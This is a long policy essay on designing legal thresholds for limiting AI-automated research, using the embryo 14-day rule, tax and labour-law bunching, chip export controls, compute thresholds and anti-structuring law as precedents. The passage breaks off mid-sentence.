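The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that no legal system can do without vague laws. Lawmakers could replace the offence of child neglect with a limit on how many hours a child may be left alone, but courts would then convict some careful parents and acquit some neglectful ones. The precise law would be more arbitrary than the vague one because it would fit its purpose much worse. Precise laws also depend on vague ones. The age of majority is exact, yet in English law a seller can hold a minor to a contract for "necessaries", a word that courts have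 to interpret.

A limit of 50 tasks would need a definition of "task", and a cap on the computing power that AI agents use for research would need a definition of "research". Legislators can't remove the vagueness from such terms, but they have some choice about which part of the rule stays vague. They might, for example, set an exact number and have an official decide in advance what counts towards it, which is safer than letting the company decide.

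### The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

Embryo research is the closest precedent, because there too lawmakers had to restrict a scientific activity along a continuous scale. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's 1984 report found that an embryo's development is one continuous process, and that no single stage stands out biologically as the place to stop research. The committee still wanted a precise limit, to calm public anxiety.

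The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed limiting embryo research to 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and the British Medical Association proposed 14. Warnock's committee recommended 14. About a day later the primitive streak appears, a thickened band of cells from which the body's main axis develops. It also marks roughly the last stage at which an embryo can split into identical twins, so some people regard it as the beginning of an individual. These reasons support a limit of around two weeks, but they don't justify choosing 14 days over 13. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports that Warnock freely called the number arbitrary but thought a clear limit essential, because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

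Parliament adopted the 14-day limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers must stop growing an embryo when the primitive streak appears, and the Act treats the streak as having appeared after 14 days at the latest, not counting time the embryo spends frozen. The streak provides a biological reason for the line, and inspectors can check the date without a microscope. Researchers who break the limit can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

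The Act combines this bright line with a standard. Even before day 14, researchers need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which must be satisfied that the project needs human embryos. HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) records that every item before the licence committee that May concerned research. The committee had earlier put off decisions on two of them to ask for more information, and its chair discussed how many eggs and embryos some projects required. Such case-by-case judgement works for a small field but would be hard to apply to thousands of laboratories.

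For about 25 years the 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a dish. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, rather than because their technique fails.

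Calls to move the 14-day limit on embryo research mostly began as soon as it restricted what scientists could do, but British laboratories have obeyed it for the ten years since they became able to approach or pass it. Setting the limit early probably helped, since no scientist had to abandon an existing project and no company had built a business on growing embryos to day 20. The lesson for AI depends on which line a legislature chooses. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would still come ahead of practice, as the 14-day rule did, whereas a cap on the share of code that AI writes would come after several companies had passed most of the percentages anyone might pick.

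### Moving from 14 days to 28

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its prohibition on growing embryos beyond 14 days. It called for public discussion, and for specialist review of each project in countries whose laws and public opinion would permit such work, but it did not set a new time limit. The change did not affect national laws, so the British limit stayed in force.

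The HFEA took a different course in November 2024. *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, explains that scientists would apply case by case to go beyond 14 days, up to a maximum of 28. The proposal would again put a standard inside a bright line. Parliament would have to change the wording about the primitive streak as well as the number, because otherwise the streak's appearance would still end every experiment at about two weeks. Opponents of all embryo research reject the extension. According to the HFEA, some people who accept the present rule want more work on the first 14 days before anyone goes further.

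By late 2026 Parliament had not acted. The government left the HFEA's proposed reforms out of the King's Speech, which lists its planned laws for the coming session, and in May the HFEA's chair told colleagues that this was disappointing. Ruth Deech, a former HFEA chair, then asked for a parliamentary committee to study the proposals, according to PET's *House of Lords debate on fertility treatment regulation*. Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* reports that on July 1 a minister said only that the government was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had promised a report for the autumn, and in early December its *Public dialogue* still presented the future of the rule as an open question.

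A legislature that revises its limit for a stated reason has not shown that it can't hold a line, though critics of lines might see a move from 14 days to 28 as the start of a slide. Nobody at the HFEA made the sorites argument that day 15 was hardly different from day 14. Supporters of 28 days say that researchers know very little about development in the third and fourth weeks, and that after that they can study tissue from ended pregnancies. Those reasons may be good or bad, but they don't apply equally well to 29, 30 and every later day. The change would also need a vote in Parliament, in public.

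According to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026), the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 on November 10, 2026, to let scientists create embryos solely for research. Previously, they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which were too far developed for studying the first hours after fertilisation. The new law retains the 14-day maximum and forbids implanting the embryos in a womb. Opponents warn that it could lead to "designer babies", but the law keeps the ban on genetic changes that children could inherit.

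### Embryo models and other things outside the definition

Since the Warnock report, scientists have learned to grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos. Counting 14 days doesn't work for these models because no egg is fertilised, so there is no first day to count from. Some also mimic later stages without passing through the earlier ones. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says this research falls outside the existing British rules. Two British organisations published a voluntary code for it in 2024, but the council doubts that a voluntary code will be enough if the models develop features such as a capacity to feel pain.

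Treating the models as embryos also causes problems. In Australia, interpreting the law that way has effectively halted the research. The council therefore wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban implanting models for reproduction, and let a regulator try out lighter rules under supervision. People still disagree about what should matter morally about a model. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework proposed by Naomi Moris and colleagues.

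Britain's Parliament and courts had faced the problem before. The 1990 Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, but a few years later cloning made it possible to create one without fertilisation. In 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the Act did cover them, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos however scientists made them. A 2008 amendment lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, extend the definition by regulation when science changes.

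An AI law would need similar provisions. If it restricted using a model to train its successor, a company might still improve its research agents by giving an existing model better tools and more computing time, without training anything. A definition that covered all software used to build AI would close this gap but also catch ordinary programming tools that are decades old. A power to update the definition is probably more useful than a perfect first draft, though the experience with embryo research suggests that updates can be slow. The HFEA asked for broader reform of the Act in 2023, and PoliticsHome later published a complaint that the government had still not formally replied. AI companies can go through several generations of models in that time.

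### Counting days and counting automation

The 14-day rule is easy to apply because a day is the same length in every laboratory. Automation has no standard unit, so two companies could give defensible but different figures, such as 40% and 70%, for how much of the same project AI did.

The Warnock committee used days as a proxy for an embryo's stage of development, and an AI law could likewise use something countable as a proxy for automation. Companies can record how much computing power their agents use for research, how many experiments agents start without a person's approval, and how long ago a model finished training. An inspector with access to the logs could check these figures much as the HFEA checks dates.

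Computing power would be a worse proxy than an embryo's age, however. Fourteen days bring an embryo to about the same stage in 2026 as in 1984, whereas a given amount of computing power supports more capable research every year. A company can also rearrange its work to improve its figures, while an embryo's age can't be changed. The regulator would therefore need to revise the limit regularly, judging each time whether it still matched the danger. It could do this on a fixed schedule, with new figures applying only from a date announced in advance. Companies would still know the limit on any given day, but they couldn't expect it to stay the same for 36 years.

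### When one violation may be too many

Ordinary law also tolerates many violations. Police guidance in Britain suggests that officers normally take no action until a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 miles an hour, so a driver doing 33 in a 30 zone will probably not be penalized. This does little harm, because a speed limit works by slowing most drivers most of the time. But if people who fear an uncontrolled intelligence explosion are right, one company's violation of a limit on AI-assisted research could undo the benefit of everyone else's compliance.

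This changes what counts as good enforcement. In traffic enforcement, 95% compliance would be very good. But suppose five companies each have a 95% chance of staying within a limit in any year, independently of one another. The chance that all five comply is about 77% over one year (0.95⁵) and about 28% over five years (0.95²⁵). For a 95% chance of no violation in five years, each company would need about a 99.8% chance of complying each year.

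Crossing the legal line need not lead to catastrophe, although the calculation treats the two as equivalent. A legislature can set the limit well below the point where it expects danger, and would have to anyway to allow for measurement error. A small violation then uses up only some of the margin, and a regulator who finds out soon enough has time to respond. She may not have time if a company far exceeds the limit with a single new model.

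Law has other methods for activities where punishment would come too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Because 7.9 kilograms wouldn't be safe either, its inspectors keep accounts of much smaller amounts and try to detect a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon. The example shows that states will accept an inexact number when a single breach could be disastrous, provided that inspection begins long before anyone reaches it. It doesn't help with the counting problem, because plutonium is much easier to measure than automation.

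The equivalent for AI research would be to require approval before a company starts a large project run mostly by agents, and to let inspectors monitor the project's logs while it is under way. Fines for companies found over the limit would still be useful, mainly because they would give companies a reason to let the inspectors in.

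## How regulated parties settle just below a threshold

A company that faces inspections and fines above a limit has a reason to stop just short of it, and critics of a line on AI research assistance predict that laboratories would do the same. Economists call an excess of cases just below a threshold "bunching". They have measured it in responses to taxes and labour laws, and the semiconductor industry offers a well-documented technological example.

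### Who moves and who stays put

Suppose a law lets laboratories automate up to 50 research tasks freely but requires any laboratory that automates more to undergo a yearly outside audit costing $9 million. Laboratories that would automate 50 or fewer tasks without the law are unaffected. The others must choose between paying for the audit and cutting back to 50.

Cutting back by one task costs little, because a laboratory at its natural level has already stopped where one more task would bring it almost nothing. Each further cut costs more than the last. As an illustration, let

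profit given up = $0.25 million × (natural level − 50)²

A laboratory cuts back if this is less than the $9 million it saves:

0.25 × (natural level − 50)² < 9

(natural level − 50)² < 36

natural level < 56

Laboratories with natural levels from 51 to 55 therefore drop to 50. A laboratory at 54 gives up $4 million to save $9 million, but one at 60 would have to give up $25 million, so it pays for the audit and stays at 60. The width of the range is the square root of the ratio of the burden to the cost factor, here √(9/0.25) = 6, so quadrupling the burden would only double the width.

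If ten laboratories would naturally settle at each number of tasks, 50 laboratories would move down to join the ten already at 50 tasks, leaving a spike of 60 laboratories followed by a gap. Researchers can also work backwards from the spike by dividing the 50 extra laboratories by the usual ten. This gives a range of about five tasks, which indicates how much laboratories will sacrifice to avoid the burden.

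### Bunching in France and Pakistan

Around 2000, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also had to form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its employment contracts to the government every month. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) measured the effect of these rules using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers.

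The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France it bulged just below the threshold of 50 employees, dropped sharply at 50, and returned to a smooth but lower curve at about 59. For larger firms, the duties had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. They cost a firm with 59 employees about €14,000 a year, which is roughly the extra profit, estimated from accounting data, that a firm would earn by growing from 49 to 59. Such a firm is at the tipping point, like the laboratory with a natural level of 56.

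Pakistan's income tax gave people an even stronger reason to bunch, because crossing a cutoff raised the tax rate on their whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so one more rupee of income added about 7,500 rupees of tax. People slightly above the cutoff could have worked less and kept more. Kleven and Waseem examined about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008 in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012). They had to correct for rounding, which could look like bunching because the cutoffs were round numbers and almost 60% of the self-employed reported their incomes in whole thousands.

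Clear bunching remained after that correction. Yet 50% to 80% of the self-employed people who would have been better off earning less stayed where they were, as did about 90% of wage earners in that position. People with more experience of filing returns were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that many didn't understand the tax. A reform in 2008 let wage earners choose a schedule without sudden jumps, and the bunching at their old cutoffs disappeared. A little remained at 500,000 rupees, where people below the cutoff could still avoid filing a return.

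Most parties don't settle just below a threshold. A French firm with 20 employees or 200 had no reason to move to 49, and many Pakistani taxpayers who had good reason to move did nothing. This inertia is less reassuring for AI, because a law on automated research would apply to a few large companies whose lawyers would study the threshold closely.

### When staying under is the point

Bunching can mean that a rule is working. If a legislature fears automation and caps it at 50 tasks, a laboratory that stops at 50 instead of 55 has done what the legislature wanted. Andrew Yoon worried about companies getting close to a line, but if a laboratory just below a limit is dangerous, the limit is too high and should be lowered.

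The French law, by contrast, was meant to give employees representation and safer workplaces, not to keep firms small, so a firm that stayed at 49 escaped the duties without doing anything for its staff. The audit in the example above is similar. It may leave five laboratories unaudited at 50 tasks when they would otherwise have been audited at 55. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the audits find.

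It also matters whether the activity itself falls or only the number that measures it. Garicano and colleagues found that employees worked about 3.6% more hours a year in firms just below the threshold, and that these firms invested more per worker, which made up for some of the workers they hadn't hired. They also checked whether owners had divided their businesses into small companies, but this could not be the whole explanation because stand-alone firms also bunched below the threshold.

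In Pakistan, about two-thirds of the response by wage earners appeared in the wages their employers reported. Those wages are hard to understate, so these workers probably did change what they earned. The self-employed reported their own incomes and rarely faced an audit, so some of their bunching may have reflected underreporting rather than lower earnings.

Another Pakistani rule is closer to a limit on the share of research that AI does. People who got half or more of their income from self-employment paid tax at higher rates on all of it. Excluding those who reported exactly half, Kleven and Waseem found an excess of people just under half and a sharp drop above it. Some people had evidently shifted income between categories. A laboratory could similarly stay under a limit on AI's share of research by reclassifying work, or by adding human work while AI does as much as before.

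### Chips built to fit beneath a limit

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation and its development of military AI. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing and communication. The processing limit was 4,800 on a scale now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The communication limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of data exchanged with other chips.

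A manufacturer could escape the rule by reducing either figure. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reduced communication speed. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links. In 2023 it modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Main reduction from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | |
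| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Links 33% slower |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Links 56% slower |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Processing 85% lower than the H100 |

Slower links between chips slow the training of a large model, because its many chips constantly exchange results, but good software can recover some of the lost speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. Its engineers wrote their own communication software and limited how many groups of chips each piece of data had to reach.

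The US government closed this gap in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical limits with two simplified tiers. The new rule did not use link speed as a criterion, so the processing scores of the A800 and H800 were enough to bring them under it. It also added performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop customers from getting around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. The upper tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Chips in the lower tier could qualify for a new exception, under which the exporter notified the bureau in advance and the bureau decided whether to require a licence.

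Nvidia redesigned its products again. The lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The new H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia also cut the TPP of a gaming chip, the RTX 4090, by about 11%, from nearly 5,300 to about 4,700, which was under the limit of 4,800 for chips not meant for data centres.

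Nvidia cut much more processing power from the H20 than from the H800, so the second rule worked better than the first by its own measure. But neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20's was higher than the H100's (4,000 GB/s against 3,350). When a chip runs a model to answer questions, it often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them, which became more important as companies developed models that reason at length before answering. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, citing its memory and link speeds.

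The policy changed direction that December, when, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing score, in return for a 25% fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. The bureau, which had presumed that it would deny such exports, now considers them case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Because both limits apply, a manufacturer can't qualify by reducing only the figure that matters least.

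Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a competing AMD chip, the MI325X, a TPP of 20,800. The MI325X is only 1% below the limit, but that isn't bunching. Being just below a limit is evidence of avoidance only if the limit came first, and AMD released the MI325X before the rule existed. The bureau names the chip as an example of what the rule covers, so it presumably set the limit to fit the chip.

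The January rule also makes it harder to design a chip around the limits. It applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The exporter must explain any change to a chip's specifications, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

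These limits covered shipping chips but not renting them. For example, a Chinese company could use restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler described this to Congress as "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

The bureau responded on November 16, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and other listed countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 750 H100s or H200s. Linked data centres are counted together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for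 some American companies.

The new threshold doesn't count how long the chips run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with a combined TPP of about 32 million, almost three times the limit. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. On 750 such chips, the same work would take about 155 days if they ran equally efficiently. A company that stays under the limit can thus still train that model, but it has to wait about three months longer, which somewhat helps a policy meant to preserve a lead.

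### Limits on training compute

Two prominent AI laws set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

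A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. To stay below the European threshold, Meta would have had to cut the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens by almost three-quarters.

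Nobody has shown that any developer kept a model just under either threshold, but bunching would be hard to detect. The French bulge was visible among some 200,000 firms, whereas only a few dozen models come near these limits. Most leading developers also keep their training computation secret, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

There is also good reason to expect little bunching under these laws. The duties are mostly testing, reporting and publishing safety plans, which cost far less than a leading developer would lose by releasing a clearly weaker model. In the formula for the laboratories, the burden is small and the cost factor is large, so only a narrow range of models would be worth shrinking. The absence of bunching is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if crossing a threshold meant stopping.

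Developers often build a model by modifying an earlier one, so the laws need a way to count modifications. California adds the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning or other major modifications to that of the original training. European guidelines from 2025 suggest that a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could use 0.9 × 10²⁵ to modify it and stay below the threshold. The changes might still matter a great deal, because a small amount of well-chosen training can remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill.

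Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. Suppose that giving a model ten times as much computing power for each question improves its answers as much as tripling its training compute would. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under California's threshold, would then perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶. Better algorithms have a similar effect. If they improve threefold each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, then two years from now 10²⁶ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ today.

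The European law partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. A company that limits its training to stay just under the threshold can't be sure of escaping the duties, but the Commission then has to make the case for imposing them.

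### What a limit on AI-assisted research would leave unmeasured

A limit on AI-assisted research would give companies similar choices. If a law capped the share of experiments that agents start on their own, a laboratory could have an employee approve a hundred experiments each morning with one click. If the law instead capped the computing power that agents use for research, the laboratory could move some of their work to a product-testing budget. In both cases the measured quantity would fall, but the research might continue almost unchanged.

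How much a cap achieves depends on how much work a company can move and how useful that work remains. In simplified form,

real reduction = measured reduction × (1 − share moved × usefulness of moved work)

Suppose a laboratory's agents use 130 units of computing power a month on research and the cap is 100, so the laboratory has to cut 30 units. If it moves all 30 to the testing budget and the work is half as useful there, the real reduction is 15 units. If inspectors check the testing budget too and the laboratory can move only 6 of the 30 units, the real reduction is 27.

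The threshold should therefore apply to something closely tied to the harm. The total computing power used by agents would be a better measure than computing power labelled "research", because a company couldn't reduce it by relabelling. A regulator can also set thresholds on several measures and apply the rule to a company that exceeds any of them, but this makes the law harder to follow. A commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its 2022 chip rule was so complex that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations.

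It should also be hard to lower the measured number without reducing the danger. Cutting the H800's link speed did limited damage to its performance because software could recover part of what was lost, but no software could restore the 85% of calculating power removed to lower the H20's processing score. For AI research, a regulator could test a proposed measure by asking engineers how they would halve it without slowing their work. If they can think of a way in an afternoon, the measure is a poor one.

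Finally, regulators have to revise a threshold quickly once companies adapt to it. The US government took about a year to close the gap that allowed the A800, and another 18 months to restrict the H20. Long notice would let companies act before a revision takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the short notice for its 2022 rule by pointing out that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A laboratory with six months' notice could likewise rush to finish its most automated projects.

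Building a product around a threshold is also riskier when regulators can revise it quickly. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, after the government restricted the chip in 2025. A laboratory would have less reason to reorganise its research around a gap in the rules if the regulator might close it within three months.

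## How salami-slicing works and how law counters it

A company that stays just below a threshold gives something up, as Nvidia did when it made weaker chips for China. Salami-slicing can let a company give up less, because it still does everything the rule was meant to stop or supervise, but in portions. People usually trace the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader who got rid of Hungary's other parties a slice at a time in the 1940s.

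Salami-slicing takes two forms. In splitting, someone divides one act into pieces that each fall under the threshold. A laboratory might turn one automated project that needs approval into ten smaller ones that don't. In creeping, someone crosses the line openly but in such small steps that no single step seems worth punishing. Courts and tax offices have long dealt with splitting and have fairly good methods against it, but creeping is harder to stop.

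### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for money laundering. Someone with $19,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,500. Under the federal rule *Aggregation*, published in the eCFR, a bank must treat the deposits as one transaction if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day, even if they are made at different branches.

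The depositor might use two companies instead. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, covers this in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). Banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if one person owns them all. They can drop the presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's bills. The bank then adds a $6,000 deposit by the first company to a $5,000 deposit by the second and files a report.

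Any rule that adds up separate acts must set a period for counting them, and that period determines how much a patient person can do without triggering the rule. If deposits are totaled daily, someone who deposits exactly $10,000 on each of 250 business days can bank $2.5 million a year without a report. FinCEN uses a longer period for shops and other businesses that receive cash from customers, adding later payments to the first one for a year.

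Congress closed the remaining gap in 1986 by making the splitting itself a crime, known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who splits up a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a report, or who helps someone else do it. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The law applies even if the money was earned legally.

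The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in Nevada in 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. With the casino's help, he went from bank to bank buying checks for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him of structuring. At that time the law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the trial judge had told the jury that Ratzlaf didn't need to know that splitting the money was illegal.

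The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the defendant could be convicted only if he knew that splitting his payments was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that people may split payments without bad intent, as when a business owner takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. She also quoted an 1873 decision about a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more, which accepted that a person could lawfully pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that someone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to get around a reporting rule already knows that the law regulates such transactions, and can't claim that he had no warning.

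According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the ruling because agents had seldom collected evidence of what the suspects knew about the law. Congress sided with Blackmun within nine months, removing the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the person acted to avoid a report, so Ginsburg's business owner would be guilty.

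### What it costs to ask about purpose

A shopkeeper who makes the same two deposits because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash would be innocent. The bank's records would look the same in both cases, so a court has to find out why each woman did it. The $10,000 line was supposed to make that inquiry unnecessary. Purpose takes far longer to investigate than a dollar amount, but it is a narrower question than whether a company kept "meaningful human control", and letters or witnesses can sometimes settle it.

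In practice, investigators often skipped the inquiry. A federal watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money over suspected structuring. In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), it found that the money was legally earned in 91% of the 278 sampled cases where the source could be determined. Many of the owners ran restaurants, jewellery shops or petrol stations. In 231 cases the watchdog found no tax violation either, and the owners in those cases forfeited $17.3 million, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017).

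Agents generally relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before questioning the owner. Prosecutors had encouraged these "quick hits" because drug and laundering cases take longer. TIGTA counted 54 cases in which owners gave a reasonable explanation, and in most of them it found no sign that anyone had checked the explanation. In 2014 the IRS restricted the programme to illegally earned money, apart from exceptional cases, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

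The same thing could happen under an AI law. A regulator can easily spot a pattern of small research runs, but establishing the reason for it takes a lot of work. A regulator who needs results may find it easier to pursue a start-up with tidy records and few lawyers than a large laboratory with many.

Lowering a reporting threshold doesn't stop people from splitting transactions to stay under it. In designated parts of Texas and New Mexico, money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the government is encouraging these businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under $1,000.

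### Adding up without asking why

European judges have taken a different approach to environmental assessments. Since the 1980s, EU law has required authorities to assess any project that could have significant environmental effects before approving it. Governments may use size thresholds to decide which projects need an assessment. Ireland exempted new forests of up to 70 hectares, peat extraction on less than 50 and land reclamation on less than 100.

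In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice found that these thresholds broke EU law for two reasons. Ireland had considered only the size of projects, although a small project can destroy a rare bog. It had also failed to ensure that developers couldn't stay under the thresholds by splitting projects.

Ireland did have a rule against splitting forestry projects, which added up adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant within three years. But different developers could still plant next to each other. For example, the Pettigo Plateau, a bog that featured in the case, covers about 2,097 hectares, so thirty developers with just under 70 hectares each could have planted all of it without an assessment.

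Harm can also accumulate when nobody has split a project. A survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape in western Ireland, found 59 recent reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Together they destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological remains, and no one had assessed any of them.

Ireland objected that the European Commission, which brought the case, had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The European Court of Justice said the Commission didn't have to, because the fault was in the law's wording, which let projects escape. Unlike an American court trying a structuring case, the court didn't need to examine anyone's motives.

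InforMEA's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) concerns the M-30, Madrid's ring road, which the city was rebuilding as a number of separate projects. The court held that the purpose of the assessment law "cannot be circumvented by the splitting of projects", as quoted by JASPERS (2016), a body that advises on EU-funded projects. The court used the same reasoning in a case about power lines. InforMEA notes that a line longer than 15 kilometres needs an assessment even if it crosses a border and one country contains less than 15 kilometres of it.

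These rulings had less effect in practice than in law. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* points out that the M-30 was almost finished when the campaigners won. Ireland lowered its thresholds for forests and peat after the 1999 judgment, according to Land Portal. Yet in June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* announced a new case, because people were still cutting peat without assessments, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and local authorities were not stopping them.

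Peat extraction at Clonfinane, an Irish bog, began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By the time someone asked in 1996 whether it needed one, the site had already grown past 50 hectares. A rule based on cumulative size is of little use unless someone tracks the total.

The EU's Merger Regulation of 2004 requires large enough companies to report a merger to the European Commission before completing it. The main test requires, among other things, that at least two of the companies each have sales of more than €250 million in the EU. When a company buys part of another business, only the sales of that part count on the seller's side. This rule alone would let a buyer acquire a large business in small parts without ever reporting anything.

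To prevent this, the regulation treats all such deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal, whatever the reason for splitting them. Suppose a large company buys a division with €200 million in EU sales, and 18 months later buys another with €100 million from the same seller. Neither purchase reaches €250 million, but together they do, so the second makes both reportable.

| Rule | Period | Whose acts count together | Does purpose matter? |
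|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reports on cash | One business day | The same person's, at all branches | No |
| US reports on cash paid to businesses | One year from the first payment | The same payer's | No |
| US structuring offence | None | Anyone's who splits or helps to split | Yes |
| Irish forest rule of 1996 | Three years | The same applicant's, on adjacent land | No |
| EU merger rule | Two years | The same buyer's and seller's | No |

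Rules that ignore purpose can be applied as mechanically as the threshold they protect. They also create a new arbitrary line, since companies that wait 25 months between deals escape the merger rule. But few companies want to wait that long for something they need now. Waiting would be an even greater disadvantage in AI research, where a laboratory may produce several generations of models in a year. A one-year period might stop most splitting over time without anyone having to prove a motive.

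### Steps too small to punish

The authority can sometimes see every step and still let each one pass, because no single step seems serious enough to be worth stopping. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, described this in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about, going a little deeper each time, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

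The political scientist Richard Maass, in *Salami Tactics* (2021), describes how states use salami-slicing against each other. A country repeatedly takes something small before anyone can prevent it. Each time, its opponent has to choose between accepting the loss and risking a war to reverse it. The tactic works as long as the opponent prefers to accept the loss.

A regulator faces the same choice on a smaller scale. She should act when

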